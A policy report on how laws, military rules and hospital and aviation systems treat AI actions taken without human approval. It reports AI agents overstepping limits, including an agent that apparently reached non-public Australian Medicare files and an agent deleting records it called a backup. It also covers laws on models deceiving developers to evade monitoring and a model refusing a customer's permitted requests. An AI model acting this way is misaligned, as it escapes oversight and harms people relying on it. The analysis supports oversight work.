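Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must report such an incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

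Suppose an ambulance service uses a high-risk system to assign vehicles, and its rules require a dispatcher to approve each reassignment. A fault lets the system reassign ten ambulances without approval. If every patient still gets help in time, there is no serious incident. If a patient dies because the reassignments delayed help, the system's provider must report it within ten days. The same deadline would apply if the dispatcher had approved a bad recommendation and the patient had died, because approval doesn't affect whether the event is reportable.

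Two other parts of the Act could bring an unauthorised action to the authorities' attention even if it injured no one. If the provider learns that its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 20 requires it to investigate and inform the authorities immediately. An ambulance system that can bypass its dispatcher might well present such a risk. An unauthorised action can also infringe fundamental rights, for example by exposing someone's medical records, which would make it a serious incident without any physical injury. Both routes depend on the risk or the infringement, and the missing approval is at most evidence of it.

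Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. That duty could apply to the model underlying a coding agent, even though the agent itself would often not be a high-risk system.

The Act does not cover the drone in the valley, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company operates them. It could cover a version that the manufacturer sold to the police.

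#### California and New York

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm:

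- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

The remaining kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. No one needs to be hurt, so this is the closest the law comes to treating an escape from control as an incident in itself. But the rule covers only deception of the developer, so it would not apply if an agent told a customer, such as a shop's owner, that a deletion was a backup and he clicked "approve".

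SB 53 mentions human oversight in its definition of catastrophic risk. One type of catastrophic risk involves a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so an agent that stole $40,000 without oversight would not qualify. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which rules out most military uses.

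New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, came closer to an authorisation rule before the state amended it. The text that the legislature passed in 2025 counted a model acting on its own initiative, rather than at a user's request, as a safety incident only if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The amended Act largely follows California's definition but sets a stricter deadline, giving large developers 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

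The change makes it easier for a company to comply in both states. It also removed a New York provision that was one of the few in civil law to depend on whether anyone had requested what the model did.

#### The OECD's definitions

In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions that governments can adopt. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, including injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. It defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

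The night when the ambulances moved without approval would be a hazard, because a patient could plausibly have died. A night when the dispatcher approved ten dangerous reassignments and, by luck, nobody was harmed would be a hazard for the same reason. The definition of a hazard therefore covers many unauthorised actions that the definition of an incident leaves out, but only because they could have caused harm. The definitions don't require anyone to report anything.

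### Harm and authorisation as triggers

Regulators have good reasons to start with harm when defining an incident. Harm is hard to hide because victims and their families notice it. Requiring harm also keeps the number of reports manageable. If every breach counted, a service whose agents take 1,000 unauthorised actions a day would have to file 365,000 reports a year, most of them about minor breaches such as running a test in the wrong folder.

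However, many unauthorised actions may occur before one causes reportable harm. If each unauthorised action has a 1 in 200 chance of causing harm serious enough to report, there is a 61% chance that the first 100 produce no report ($0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$). A regulator who saw no incidents would have little idea that the approval step had failed 100 times. The company might know, but only if it kept its own log.

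Limiting the rule to lethal and irreversible actions would remove most of the trivial reports. Anthropic found that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls were irreversible. If the same share of unauthorised actions were irreversible, the 1,000 daily breaches would include eight such actions, or about 2,900 a year. An agency could read that many reports. The true share might be higher, since an agent that ignores one limit may be more likely to ignore others.

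An authorisation trigger cannot replace a harm trigger, because a commander who gives very broad approvals would have almost nothing to report, however many civilians died. A combined rule would require a report whenever an action caused serious harm, or whenever a lethal or irreversible action went ahead without valid approval. Whoever files the report would also have to record how broad the approval was.

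House section 1501 comes closest to this combination because its definition covers both harm and operation outside approved limits. It would need to define "guardrails" more clearly, set a fixed deadline, and cover people who exceed their authority.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Is a missing authorisation enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Defines failures and unintended engagements | No reporting duty | None | No |
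| Directive 2311.01 | Credible information about a possible law of war violation | Unit commander, up the chain of command | Immediately | No |
| Nuclear codes (Nucflash) | Accidental, unauthorised or unexplained event | Military units, to the National Military Command Center | Minutes | Only with a risk of nuclear war |
| House section 1501 (proposed) | Harm, operation outside guardrails, degraded missions, near misses | Reporter unspecified, to a designated official | "Prompt" | Probably, if the limit counts as a guardrail |
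| Senate committee repository (proposed) | Failures, unintended behaviour, near misses | To the repository | No deadline reported | Not by itself |
| HALO Act (proposed) | Operational incidents, failures, unintended behaviour | Reporter unspecified, to the testing director | None for the repository; six-monthly reports to Congress | Unclear |
| S. 4656 (proposed) | Security breaches and newly found concerning behaviour | Model supplier, to an under secretary | 72 hours or 7 days | Only if material and not already disclosed |
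| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm, infrastructure disruption, rights violations | Provider, to national authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | No |
| California SB 53 | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe; some deception of developers | Developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Largely as in California | Large developer, to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |
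| OECD definitions | Harm (incident) or plausible harm (hazard) | No reporting duty | None | No |

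## How would particular unauthorised actions be classified?

The illustrative grid below sorts incidents by both who approved an action and what the action did. None of the existing or proposed rules does this, and no one has adopted the grid as a standard.

The rows describe the approval, which can be valid, exceeded by the action, missing, given by someone without the authority to give it, or given only after the event. The last two are also cases of no valid approval, but they have their own rows because they look like approvals on paper, and someone could use them to hide a breach.

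The columns classify actions by their consequences. An action is blocked if someone or something stopped it before it took effect. The effects of actions that weren't blocked are either reversible or irreversible. Lethal actions have a separate column, which includes any strike that was likely to kill, even if everyone survived.

| Approval | Blocked | Reversible | Irreversible | Lethal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
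| Valid | | | | Case 2: approved strike on civilians |
| Exceeded | | Case 3: drone leaves its area and returns | Radar destroyed at 16:10 | |
| Absent | Case 4: unapproved shot that a supervisor stops | Case 5: agent deletes records, backup exists | Case 5 without a backup; case 6: Medicare portal | Case 1: unapproved strike on a lawful target |
| Wrong person | | | Lieutenant extends the mission, drone destroys a radar | |
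| Afterwards | | | | Case 1, if the commander later endorses it |

### Placing the cases

**Case 1.** The drone is supposed to get approval before every strike, but a software fault makes it attack a crewed enemy radar truck without it. The truck is a lawful target and no civilians are nearby. If the commander says afterwards that she would have approved, the strike moves to the bottom row.

**Case 2.** An officer approves a strike on a television van that he takes for a radar truck, and the journalists inside die. His approval was valid if he had an adequate image and time to refuse. If his screen showed only a button to approve the strike, authorisation should be classified as "absent". Investigators may need weeks to establish what he saw and how long he had, so a first report should be able to leave the classification open.

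**Case 3.** A drone approved to operate in one valley drifts over the next, circles for four minutes and returns without firing. If it had destroyed an uncrewed radar there, the case would belong one column to the right.

**Case 4.** The drone starts its dive without approval, and the supervising officer aborts the dive. The fault could be the same as in case 1, and the outcome differs only because the officer was watching.

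**Case 5.** An agent deletes a shop's sales records without asking the owner. The deletion counts as reversible if the records can be restored from a backup, and as irreversible otherwise. The Replit deletion would count as reversible because the data could be restored.

The next table shows which rules would cover each case.

| Case | Existing duty to report | Proposals that would cover it |
|---|---|---|
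| 1. Unapproved strike on a lawful target | Probably none, unless skipping human review made the strike unlawful | House section 1501, probably; Senate repository and HALO Act, as a system failure |
| 2. Approved strike on civilians | Directive 2311.01, if credible information suggests a violation | House section 1501, if the AI system caused the harm; HALO Act, as civilian casualties |
| 3. Weapon leaves its area | None | House section 1501; Senate repository and HALO Act, as a system failure |
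| 4. Unapproved shot stopped | None | House section 1501 and Senate repository, as a near miss; HALO Act, probably |
| 5. Agent deletes records | Usually none | None of the military bills |
| 6. Medicare portal | None in Australia | Australia's planned AI bill; possibly S. 4656 |

Of the four weapon cases, only the strike that a person approved is likely to come to anyone's attention under existing rules. It is also the only one that hurt civilians.

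In case 5, European data protection law could require the shop to report the loss, because the records name its customers. The same would be true if the owner had deleted the records himself by mistake. The EU's AI Act would apply only in rare cases, such as when a high-risk system harmed patients by destroying a hospital's records.

#### The Medicare portal

Case 6 is real. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it found no evidence of access to patient records.

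The research task did not authorise this. Only the Australian government could have given permission to read the non-public files, so an OpenAI employee's approval would not have been enough. The case belongs in the irreversible column because OpenAI could delete its copies but could not undo the disclosure. The column doesn't measure severity. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), yet it is in the same cell as the loss of a company's only records.

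Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates from documents that the government tabled in parliament:

- **19 June:** the agent gains access, early in the morning in eastern Australia.
- **12 August:** by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of "billions" of past runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public.
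- **11 September:** the agency's staff see the email. They confirm the weakness on 15 September.

The notice therefore came 83 days after the access and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to tell the government. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law, but it also says that the police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. Neither the police nor a court seems to have tested the claim that no law was broken.

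In November, the government accepted a review's recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would include misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents that agents cause. Such a duty would cover the Medicare case. The length of the deadline is undecided. If California's 15 days had applied from 12 August, Australia would have heard about the incident by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. But a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can't shorten the time before discovery, which here was probably the longer delay.

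In the United States, Senator Gillibrand's bill might have required a report from OpenAI, but to the Pentagon and not to Australia.

A legal duty doesn't guarantee a prompt report either. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. The agency reported 117 of the 165 breaches at least 50 days after learning of them. OpenAI, which had no such duty, took about a month to report.

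### One fault, forty shots

Suppose one software fault makes a ship's guns fire 40 shots that nobody approved. This is best classified as one incident containing 40 unauthorised actions. A report should give both numbers because they measure different things, and either alone can mislead.

If one fault causes 40 unapproved shots, a rule requiring approval for every shot has been broken 40 times. If the navy counted only faults, one that caused 400 unapproved shots would look no worse than one that caused a single shot. Trends could also be misleading. If ten faults caused one unapproved shot each in the first year and one fault caused 40 in the second, the number of incidents would fall by 90% even though the number of unapproved shots had quadrupled.

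Counting shots is misleading when someone wants to predict next year. Forty unrelated breaches in a year are good evidence of a persistent problem. With 95% confidence, the underlying rate is between about 29 and 54 a year, and a year without any is practically impossible. Forty shots from one fault are a single observation. The underlying rate of such faults could be as low as one in 40 years or as high as five or six a year. Even if it is exactly one a year, the chance that next year passes without one is

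$$e^{-1} \approx 37\%.$$

The remedy also differs. An engineer can fix one fault in an afternoon, but if 40 officers each fired without permission, the navy probably needs to improve its training or discipline.

If a rate's denominator counts shots, its numerator must count shots too. If the guns fired 10,000 shots that year, 40 of them, or 0.4%, were unapproved. A manufacturer who advertised "one incident in 10,000 shots" would make the rate look forty times lower.

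Classification also needs a rule for when one incident ends and another begins. A reasonable rule is to group actions with the same cause until someone who could stop the system learns about the fault. Suppose the 40 shots happen over three days. After the twelfth, a technician reports the fault to a commander who has no authority to waive approvals, and the commander leaves the guns running. The first 12 shots belong to an incident caused by the software, and the other 28 belong to an incident caused by the commander. If she could report all 40 as one software fault, the record would not show her decision.

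The Medicare case raises the same question. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists the access to the portal as one incident, number 1707. Bot Mutiny reports that the model reached four Australian government systems. If the cause was the same each time, that is one incident with at least four unauthorised actions. The database dates the incident 18 June, which was still the date in California, so someone who merged it with a list using the Australian date could count the incident twice.

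### What a target of zero does to reporting

Commanders can meet a target of zero unauthorised actions by not reporting them, as well as by giving very broad approvals. Suppose a brigade has 20 unauthorised actions in one year and reports half of them. Its general then says he will judge commanders on reaching zero. The next year there are 24, but officers report only a quarter. The official count falls by 40%, from 10 to 6, while the real number rises by 20%.

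An officer's choice can be put roughly as follows. Let $r$ be what it costs her to report a breach, $c$ what it costs her if someone discovers that she hid it, and $q$ the chance of discovery. If she thinks only of herself, she reports when

$$r < qc.$$

Suppose a reprimand for the breach is a loss of 1 unit to her, dismissal for hiding it is a loss of 5, and the chance of discovery is 10%. Hiding it has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 1 for reporting it, so she hides it. If a report led only to a conversation with an investigator, a loss of 0.2, she would report. She would also report if logs that she can't alter raised the chance of discovery to 30%, because the expected loss from hiding the breach would then be 1.5.

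Punishing breaches more severely raises $r$ and makes concealment more attractive, unless the penalty for hiding them or the chance of discovery also rises. Australia's plans include incentives both to report and to conceal. One recommendation is that the government explore protections for developers who disclose incidents and near misses, similar to existing limits on how officials may use what companies tell them about cyberattacks. Another is that departments consider a crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by an AI model. Before advising a client to report, a company's lawyer would want to know whether those protections apply to that crime. According to HeadTopics, companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties, but the details are not settled.

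### Never events in English hospitals

Since 2009, the National Health Service (NHS) in England has kept a list of "never events", which include operating on the wrong part of the body and leaving a swab inside a patient. NHS Improvement's *Never Events policy and framework* (2018) describes them as "wholly preventable" because strong safeguards exist that every hospital should have in place. An event can qualify even if it hurts no one. Under a rule based on approval, an unauthorised action would likewise qualify as an incident even if it caused no harm.

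Never events still happen in NHS hospitals. *What do NHS Never Events mean for patients?*, an article by the law firm Higgs LLP, gives provisional figures for the year to March 2026. Hospitals initially reported 416 never events, of which 403 met the definition. Vibe 107.6's *Gloves left inside patients and accidental organ removal* (2026) reports that 17 people had a procedure intended for somebody else. Those cases are close to the subject of this report because the patients underwent procedures they had not agreed to.

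The main problem was that many of the strong safeguards didn't exist. HSIB's *Never events*, a 2021 report by England's official investigator of healthcare accidents, analysed ten investigations and found safeguards that were "neither strong nor systemic". The investigations covered seven types of event that made up more than 96% of all never events recorded in 2018–19, though ten investigations can't show that every hospital had the same weakness.

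NHS England's *Detailed findings from the 2024 consultation on the Never Events framework* reports that the never events that became rarer were those with stronger controls, such as equipment that makes the mistake impossible. Those with weaker controls stayed at about the same level, so listing an event did not seem to make it rarer. The list and its definitions have changed several times, which makes any trend hard to interpret.

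Under the NHS policy, a process that relies only on "one staff member checking the actions of another" does not count as a strong safeguard. By that standard, an officer who looks over a drone's proposals is a weak safeguard against hitting the wrong target. A firing circuit that stays off until it receives an approval code is a much stronger safeguard against firing without approval.

Zero is therefore a more sensible target for unapproved strikes than for mistaken ones. Engineers could build barriers against cases 1, 3 and 4, but nobody has a comparable barrier against an honest officer mistaking a van for a radar truck. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates English healthcare, made the related argument in the consultation that healthcare depends on people, whereas other safety-critical industries can largely automate their strongest barriers and keep people as the last line of defence.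 Some unauthorised actions would still be hard to prevent. For example, a code stops the lieutenant from extending the mission only if he doesn't have his commander's code.

#### Changing the list

The NHS also shows how changing a definition can change a count. Removing the wrong tooth was a never event until April 2021. NHS England's *Never Events policy and framework* explains that it came off the list because patients' teeth vary so much that the available safeguards could not always prevent the mistake. That was a fair reason, and dentists still have to report such cases as ordinary safety incidents. But the number of never events would have fallen that year even if dentists had removed as many wrong teeth as before. A military could likewise lower its incident count by deciding that a limit on time or area was guidance and not a "guardrail".

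Several NHS rules make this harder to abuse. Hospitals must label an event as a possible never event even if they aren't sure. They can remove the label only if the body that pays for the care agrees, and they must record who authorised the change and why. If the definition narrows, old reports keep their labels. These rules would all be easy to apply to a register of unauthorised strikes.

#### Penalties

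In 2010 the government committed to financial penalties for hospitals that had never events. NHS Improvement removed the option in 2018 because hospitals and staff said the penalties reinforced a culture of blame. Deliberately failing to report a never event remained a serious matter and would probably breach the regulator's rules. In terms of the earlier formula, the NHS lowered $r$ while keeping $c$ high.

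Many respondents to the 2024 consultation still found the term "never event" punitive, and the public tended to take it to mean the worst kind of mistake. *Never Events framework*, NHS England's summary of the results, reports that 66% of respondents considered the system unfit for purpose. The official investigator's successor now wants to abolish the system. NHS England is looking for a replacement that would not require every event to be wholly preventable, but the 2018 framework remains in force for now.

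### Confidential reporting in aviation

American aviation deals with near misses differently. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

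In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. NASA has no power to punish anyone. The FAA generally waives fines and licence suspensions for people who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

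A similar system would suit case 4, because the officer who aborted the dive could describe the fault without first having to prove that she hadn't caused it. It would also suit an officer who approved a strike two minutes after her authority had lapsed because she misread a clock. It would not protect the lieutenant who extended the mission, because he broke the rule on purpose.

Copying the system would be harder for armed forces than for airlines. If only four people operate a drone, removing their names doesn't hide who wrote the report. The reports would also describe weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, so a force could share them only with people it trusts. Confidentiality is also hard to justify when people have been killed, because the victims' families and the public have a claim to know what happened.

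The type of report required could depend on where an action falls in the grid. Lethal and irreversible actions without valid approval would need mandatory reports that name the unit, like those hospitals must file for never events. Confidential reports would probably produce more information about blocked and reversible actions, where the main purpose of reporting is to find faults before they hurt anyone.

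Confidential reports would not produce a reliable count, because people choose whether to send them. If reports about a drone rise from 20 to 60 in a year, the drone may have become worse, or its crews may have started to trust the reporting system.

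## What evidence shows that authorisation commitments are kept?

Very little public evidence shows whether armed forces and AI companies keep their promises about human authorisation. The Pentagon's 2023 policy, a few contract terms and many official statements are public, but they only show what was promised. To establish whether these organisations kept their promises, someone independent has to check what they did afterwards, and hardly anyone outside the Pentagon can do that for military AI.

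### A ladder of evidence

If a brigade announces that an officer approved all 1,000 of its drone strikes, the announcement is weak evidence, because a brigade that had skipped some approvals would have the same reasons to make it. Evidence is stronger when it is harder to produce without following the rule. The table lists evidence from weak to strong.

| Evidence | Example | What it proves | What it leaves open |
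|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | A Pentagon official's claim that "a human is always in the loop" | What the speaker wants people to believe | Whether any rule or practice matches it |
| Written policy | Directive 3000.09 | What staff have orders to do | Whether they do it, and whether the policy will last |
| Contract term | Anthropic's ban on using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare | What the customer agreed to | Whether anyone would notice a breach |
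| Design feature | A firing circuit that stays off until it receives an approval code | The weapon is unlikely to fire without the code | Who entered the code, and what they knew |
| Internal audit | OpenAI's review of its agents' past runs, which found the Medicare breach | Somebody examined what happened | What the auditors missed or kept quiet |
| Outside check with consequences | An inspector who samples strike records and can ground the drones | Units followed the rule in the cases sampled | Whether the records are genuine |

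Only the last of these is verified compliance. If the inspector picks 300 strikes at random and finds a valid approval for each, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of strikes lacked approval. No public evidence about American military AI seems nearly this strong.

The order is rough, because a supplier that can withdraw its software at once may restrain an army more than an internal audit that nobody reads. The stronger kinds of evidence also depend on the weaker ones, because an inspector needs a written rule to compare the records with. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is so vague that an inspector could have a perfect record of a strike and still not know whether it complied.

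### Why silence proves little

An army that has never reported an unauthorised strike may have made none, or it may have made several that nobody noticed or chose to report. The more likely it is that a breach would have become known, the stronger the evidence that the army has kept its commitments.

Let $p$ be the probability, before looking at the record, that the army has broken its rule, and $d$ the probability that the public would have heard about it. If there are no false reports, the probability of a breach given silence is

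$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

Suppose an observer initially puts the chance of a breach at 50%. If independent inspectors would have exposed 90% of breaches, hearing of none lowers her estimate to about 9%. If the public would have heard of only 5% of breaches, hearing of none lowers it to about 49%. If nobody independent is looking, her estimate should stay at 50%.

A lack of reported breaches can be misleading evidence that agents are respecting their limits, because companies may disclose breaches months later. OpenAI didn't disclose the June Medicare breach until September, so an Australian official looking for reports in August would have found none.

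Silence isn't evidence of a breach either. It gives an observer little reason to change her view of the army, and she may already have good reasons to trust it, such as strict training or a weapon that can't fire without a code.

### What Congress can see

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 when there is an urgent military need. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must identify the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

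Suppose the deputy secretary waives the reviews for the radar-hunting drone on 1 March, for an expected six months. The committees should know by the end of the month, but the section doesn't require another notice if he extends the waiver in September. Basumallik and colleagues recommend that Congress require notice of extensions and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

Two earlier defence acts also require the Pentagon to inform the committees. One requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, including any that received a waiver. These reports might omit waivers from previous years, which is another reason to want notice of extensions. The other requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. If the Pentagon issued an unpublished update by its 3 September deadline, the committees should have heard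 about it by early October, even though the public has not.

| Information | Congressional defence committees | The public |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the directive | Yes, with a briefing on changes | The 2023 version |
| Waivers of the senior reviews | Notice within 30 days | Only if someone releases the notice |
| Autonomous weapons approved and deployed | Annual report | Only what officials choose to disclose |
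| Who approved a particular strike | Only if they ask and the Pentagon answers | Almost never |

These duties are more useful than a public statement, because misleading Congress is riskier than misleading a journalist, and the committees can hold hearings or cut a programme's funding. But the Pentagon writes the notices and reports itself, and they cover the approval of weapons, so they don't show who approved any particular strike.

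The House committee's draft of the next defence act would require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force by autonomous systems. This would come closer to providing the missing information, because investigators would at least know whom to question.

Under section 1533 of the 2026 act, the Pentagon must also create a standard framework for assessing its own AI by June 2027, and must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A targeting program with forty users would not count, even if it chose the targets for every drone in a theatre of war. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the exclusions could cover some of the most powerful and consequential systems.

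The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the closest the Pentagon has to an independent examiner of its weapons, reporting to the secretary of defence rather than to the people who develop or buy them. If the proposed two-thirds cut to the office's budget goes ahead, it will have to test fewer weapons or test each one less thoroughly. Even with full funding, the office could not show that a brigade kept a drone's approval setting on during a war, because its tests can show only that the drone waits for approval in a trial.

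### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented commitment on autonomous weapons is a term in Anthropic's contracts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The rules for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

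In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy in a memorandum ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He argued in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

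An "any lawful use" clause doesn't by itself remove human authorisation, because the military still has to follow the law and its own directives. But those rules allow standing authorisation, so a supplier that agrees to the clause accepts that its model may help run weapons under such authorisation.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

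The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation about an hour later and said no military contractor could do any business with the company.

#### What each side argued

Amodei argued mainly that Claude was not reliable enough for use in autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. Anthropic also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

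The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting limits stricter than the law. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in March that Anthropic had also asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a meeting on 4 December 2025 to call them in real time if they wanted an exception to one of the limits.

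If that is what Anthropic meant, the Pentagon had a strong objection. A general who needed an urgent exception would depend on reaching a company executive who knew less about the target and was outside the chain of command. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the court's order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* also quotes Amodei as saying that the limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

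Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, argued that a supplier's control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Both sides therefore agree that Anthropic could refuse to sell and that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere, but they disagree about whether the Pentagon could treat the refusal as a threat to national security.

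#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the designation she was reviewing violated the law it was based on, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that Michael had written that the company posed an unacceptable risk, then told Amodei two days later, on 4 March, that "we are very close here" on a contract.

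The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials reasonably feared Anthropic might redesign Claude so that it would not do work the Pentagon considered permitted. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that its motives did not matter under this law.

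The judges disagreed partly about whether Anthropic's limits were a matter of contract or design. Lin described the ban on autonomous warfare as purely a contract term that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The appeals court was concerned with design, because Anthropic also trains Claude to avoid some tasks. Both descriptions are partly true. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Training can therefore block a customer's requests, although the military had its own version of Claude.

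To show that it couldn't sabotage the military, Anthropic had to prove that it couldn't see or control what the military did with Claude. But stronger proof of this also gave people less reason to think the company could tell whether the Pentagon was obeying the ban.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote.

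The Pentagon has largely replaced Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the migration was nearly complete. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a CNBC interviewer asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied, "Not for sort of war activities", and also ruled out supply chain work and anything else that Anthropic refuses to do. The Pentagon may still use Claude for other work.

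Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it took the term seriously, since it gave up a contract worth up to $200 million and risked much more. The refusal does not show whether the Pentagon obeyed the term while it was in force. The outcome may also have weakened the protection the term was meant to provide, because the Pentagon now does this work with models from suppliers that accepted its conditions.

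### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI claims to have kept a similar limit without losing its contract. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the principles OpenAI published on 8 July. The company says its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, "to direct autonomous weapons systems", or for "high-stakes automated decisions".

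OpenAI's wording is wider than Anthropic's because it isn't limited to lethal force, so it would cover a drone that hunts only unmanned drones. But it could also be narrower, depending on what "direct" means. If an OpenAI model looks through radar signals and produces a list of targets, and a different program sends drones to attack everything on it, a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the other program directed the weapons, even though OpenAI's model chose the targets.

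The ban on high-stakes automated decisions might cover that case. It is less clear whether the ban would apply if an officer approved the whole list with one click. Whether the decision was still "automated" would depend on how much the officer knew and whether he could realistically have refused, and a short contract clause is unlikely to settle that question.

These limits also seem to conflict with Hegseth's order that every AI contract allow any lawful use. Officials may have made an exception for OpenAI, or the contract may forbid only what law and Pentagon policy already forbid. In the second case, the limits would add almost nothing, since Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons. Only the full contract could show which explanation is right.

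Amodei told his staff in February that the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon were "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, because his company had just lost its place to a rival. Still, OpenAI's public description of its contract gives an outsider weaker evidence than the contract term itself would.

### Who could detect a breach on a classified network?

If an officer had used Claude to run armed drones without human approval while the contract banned it, Anthropic would probably not have known. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not read the military's prompts or change the model after delivery. The military's version records a risk score for each prompt, which might have flagged the officer's requests, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

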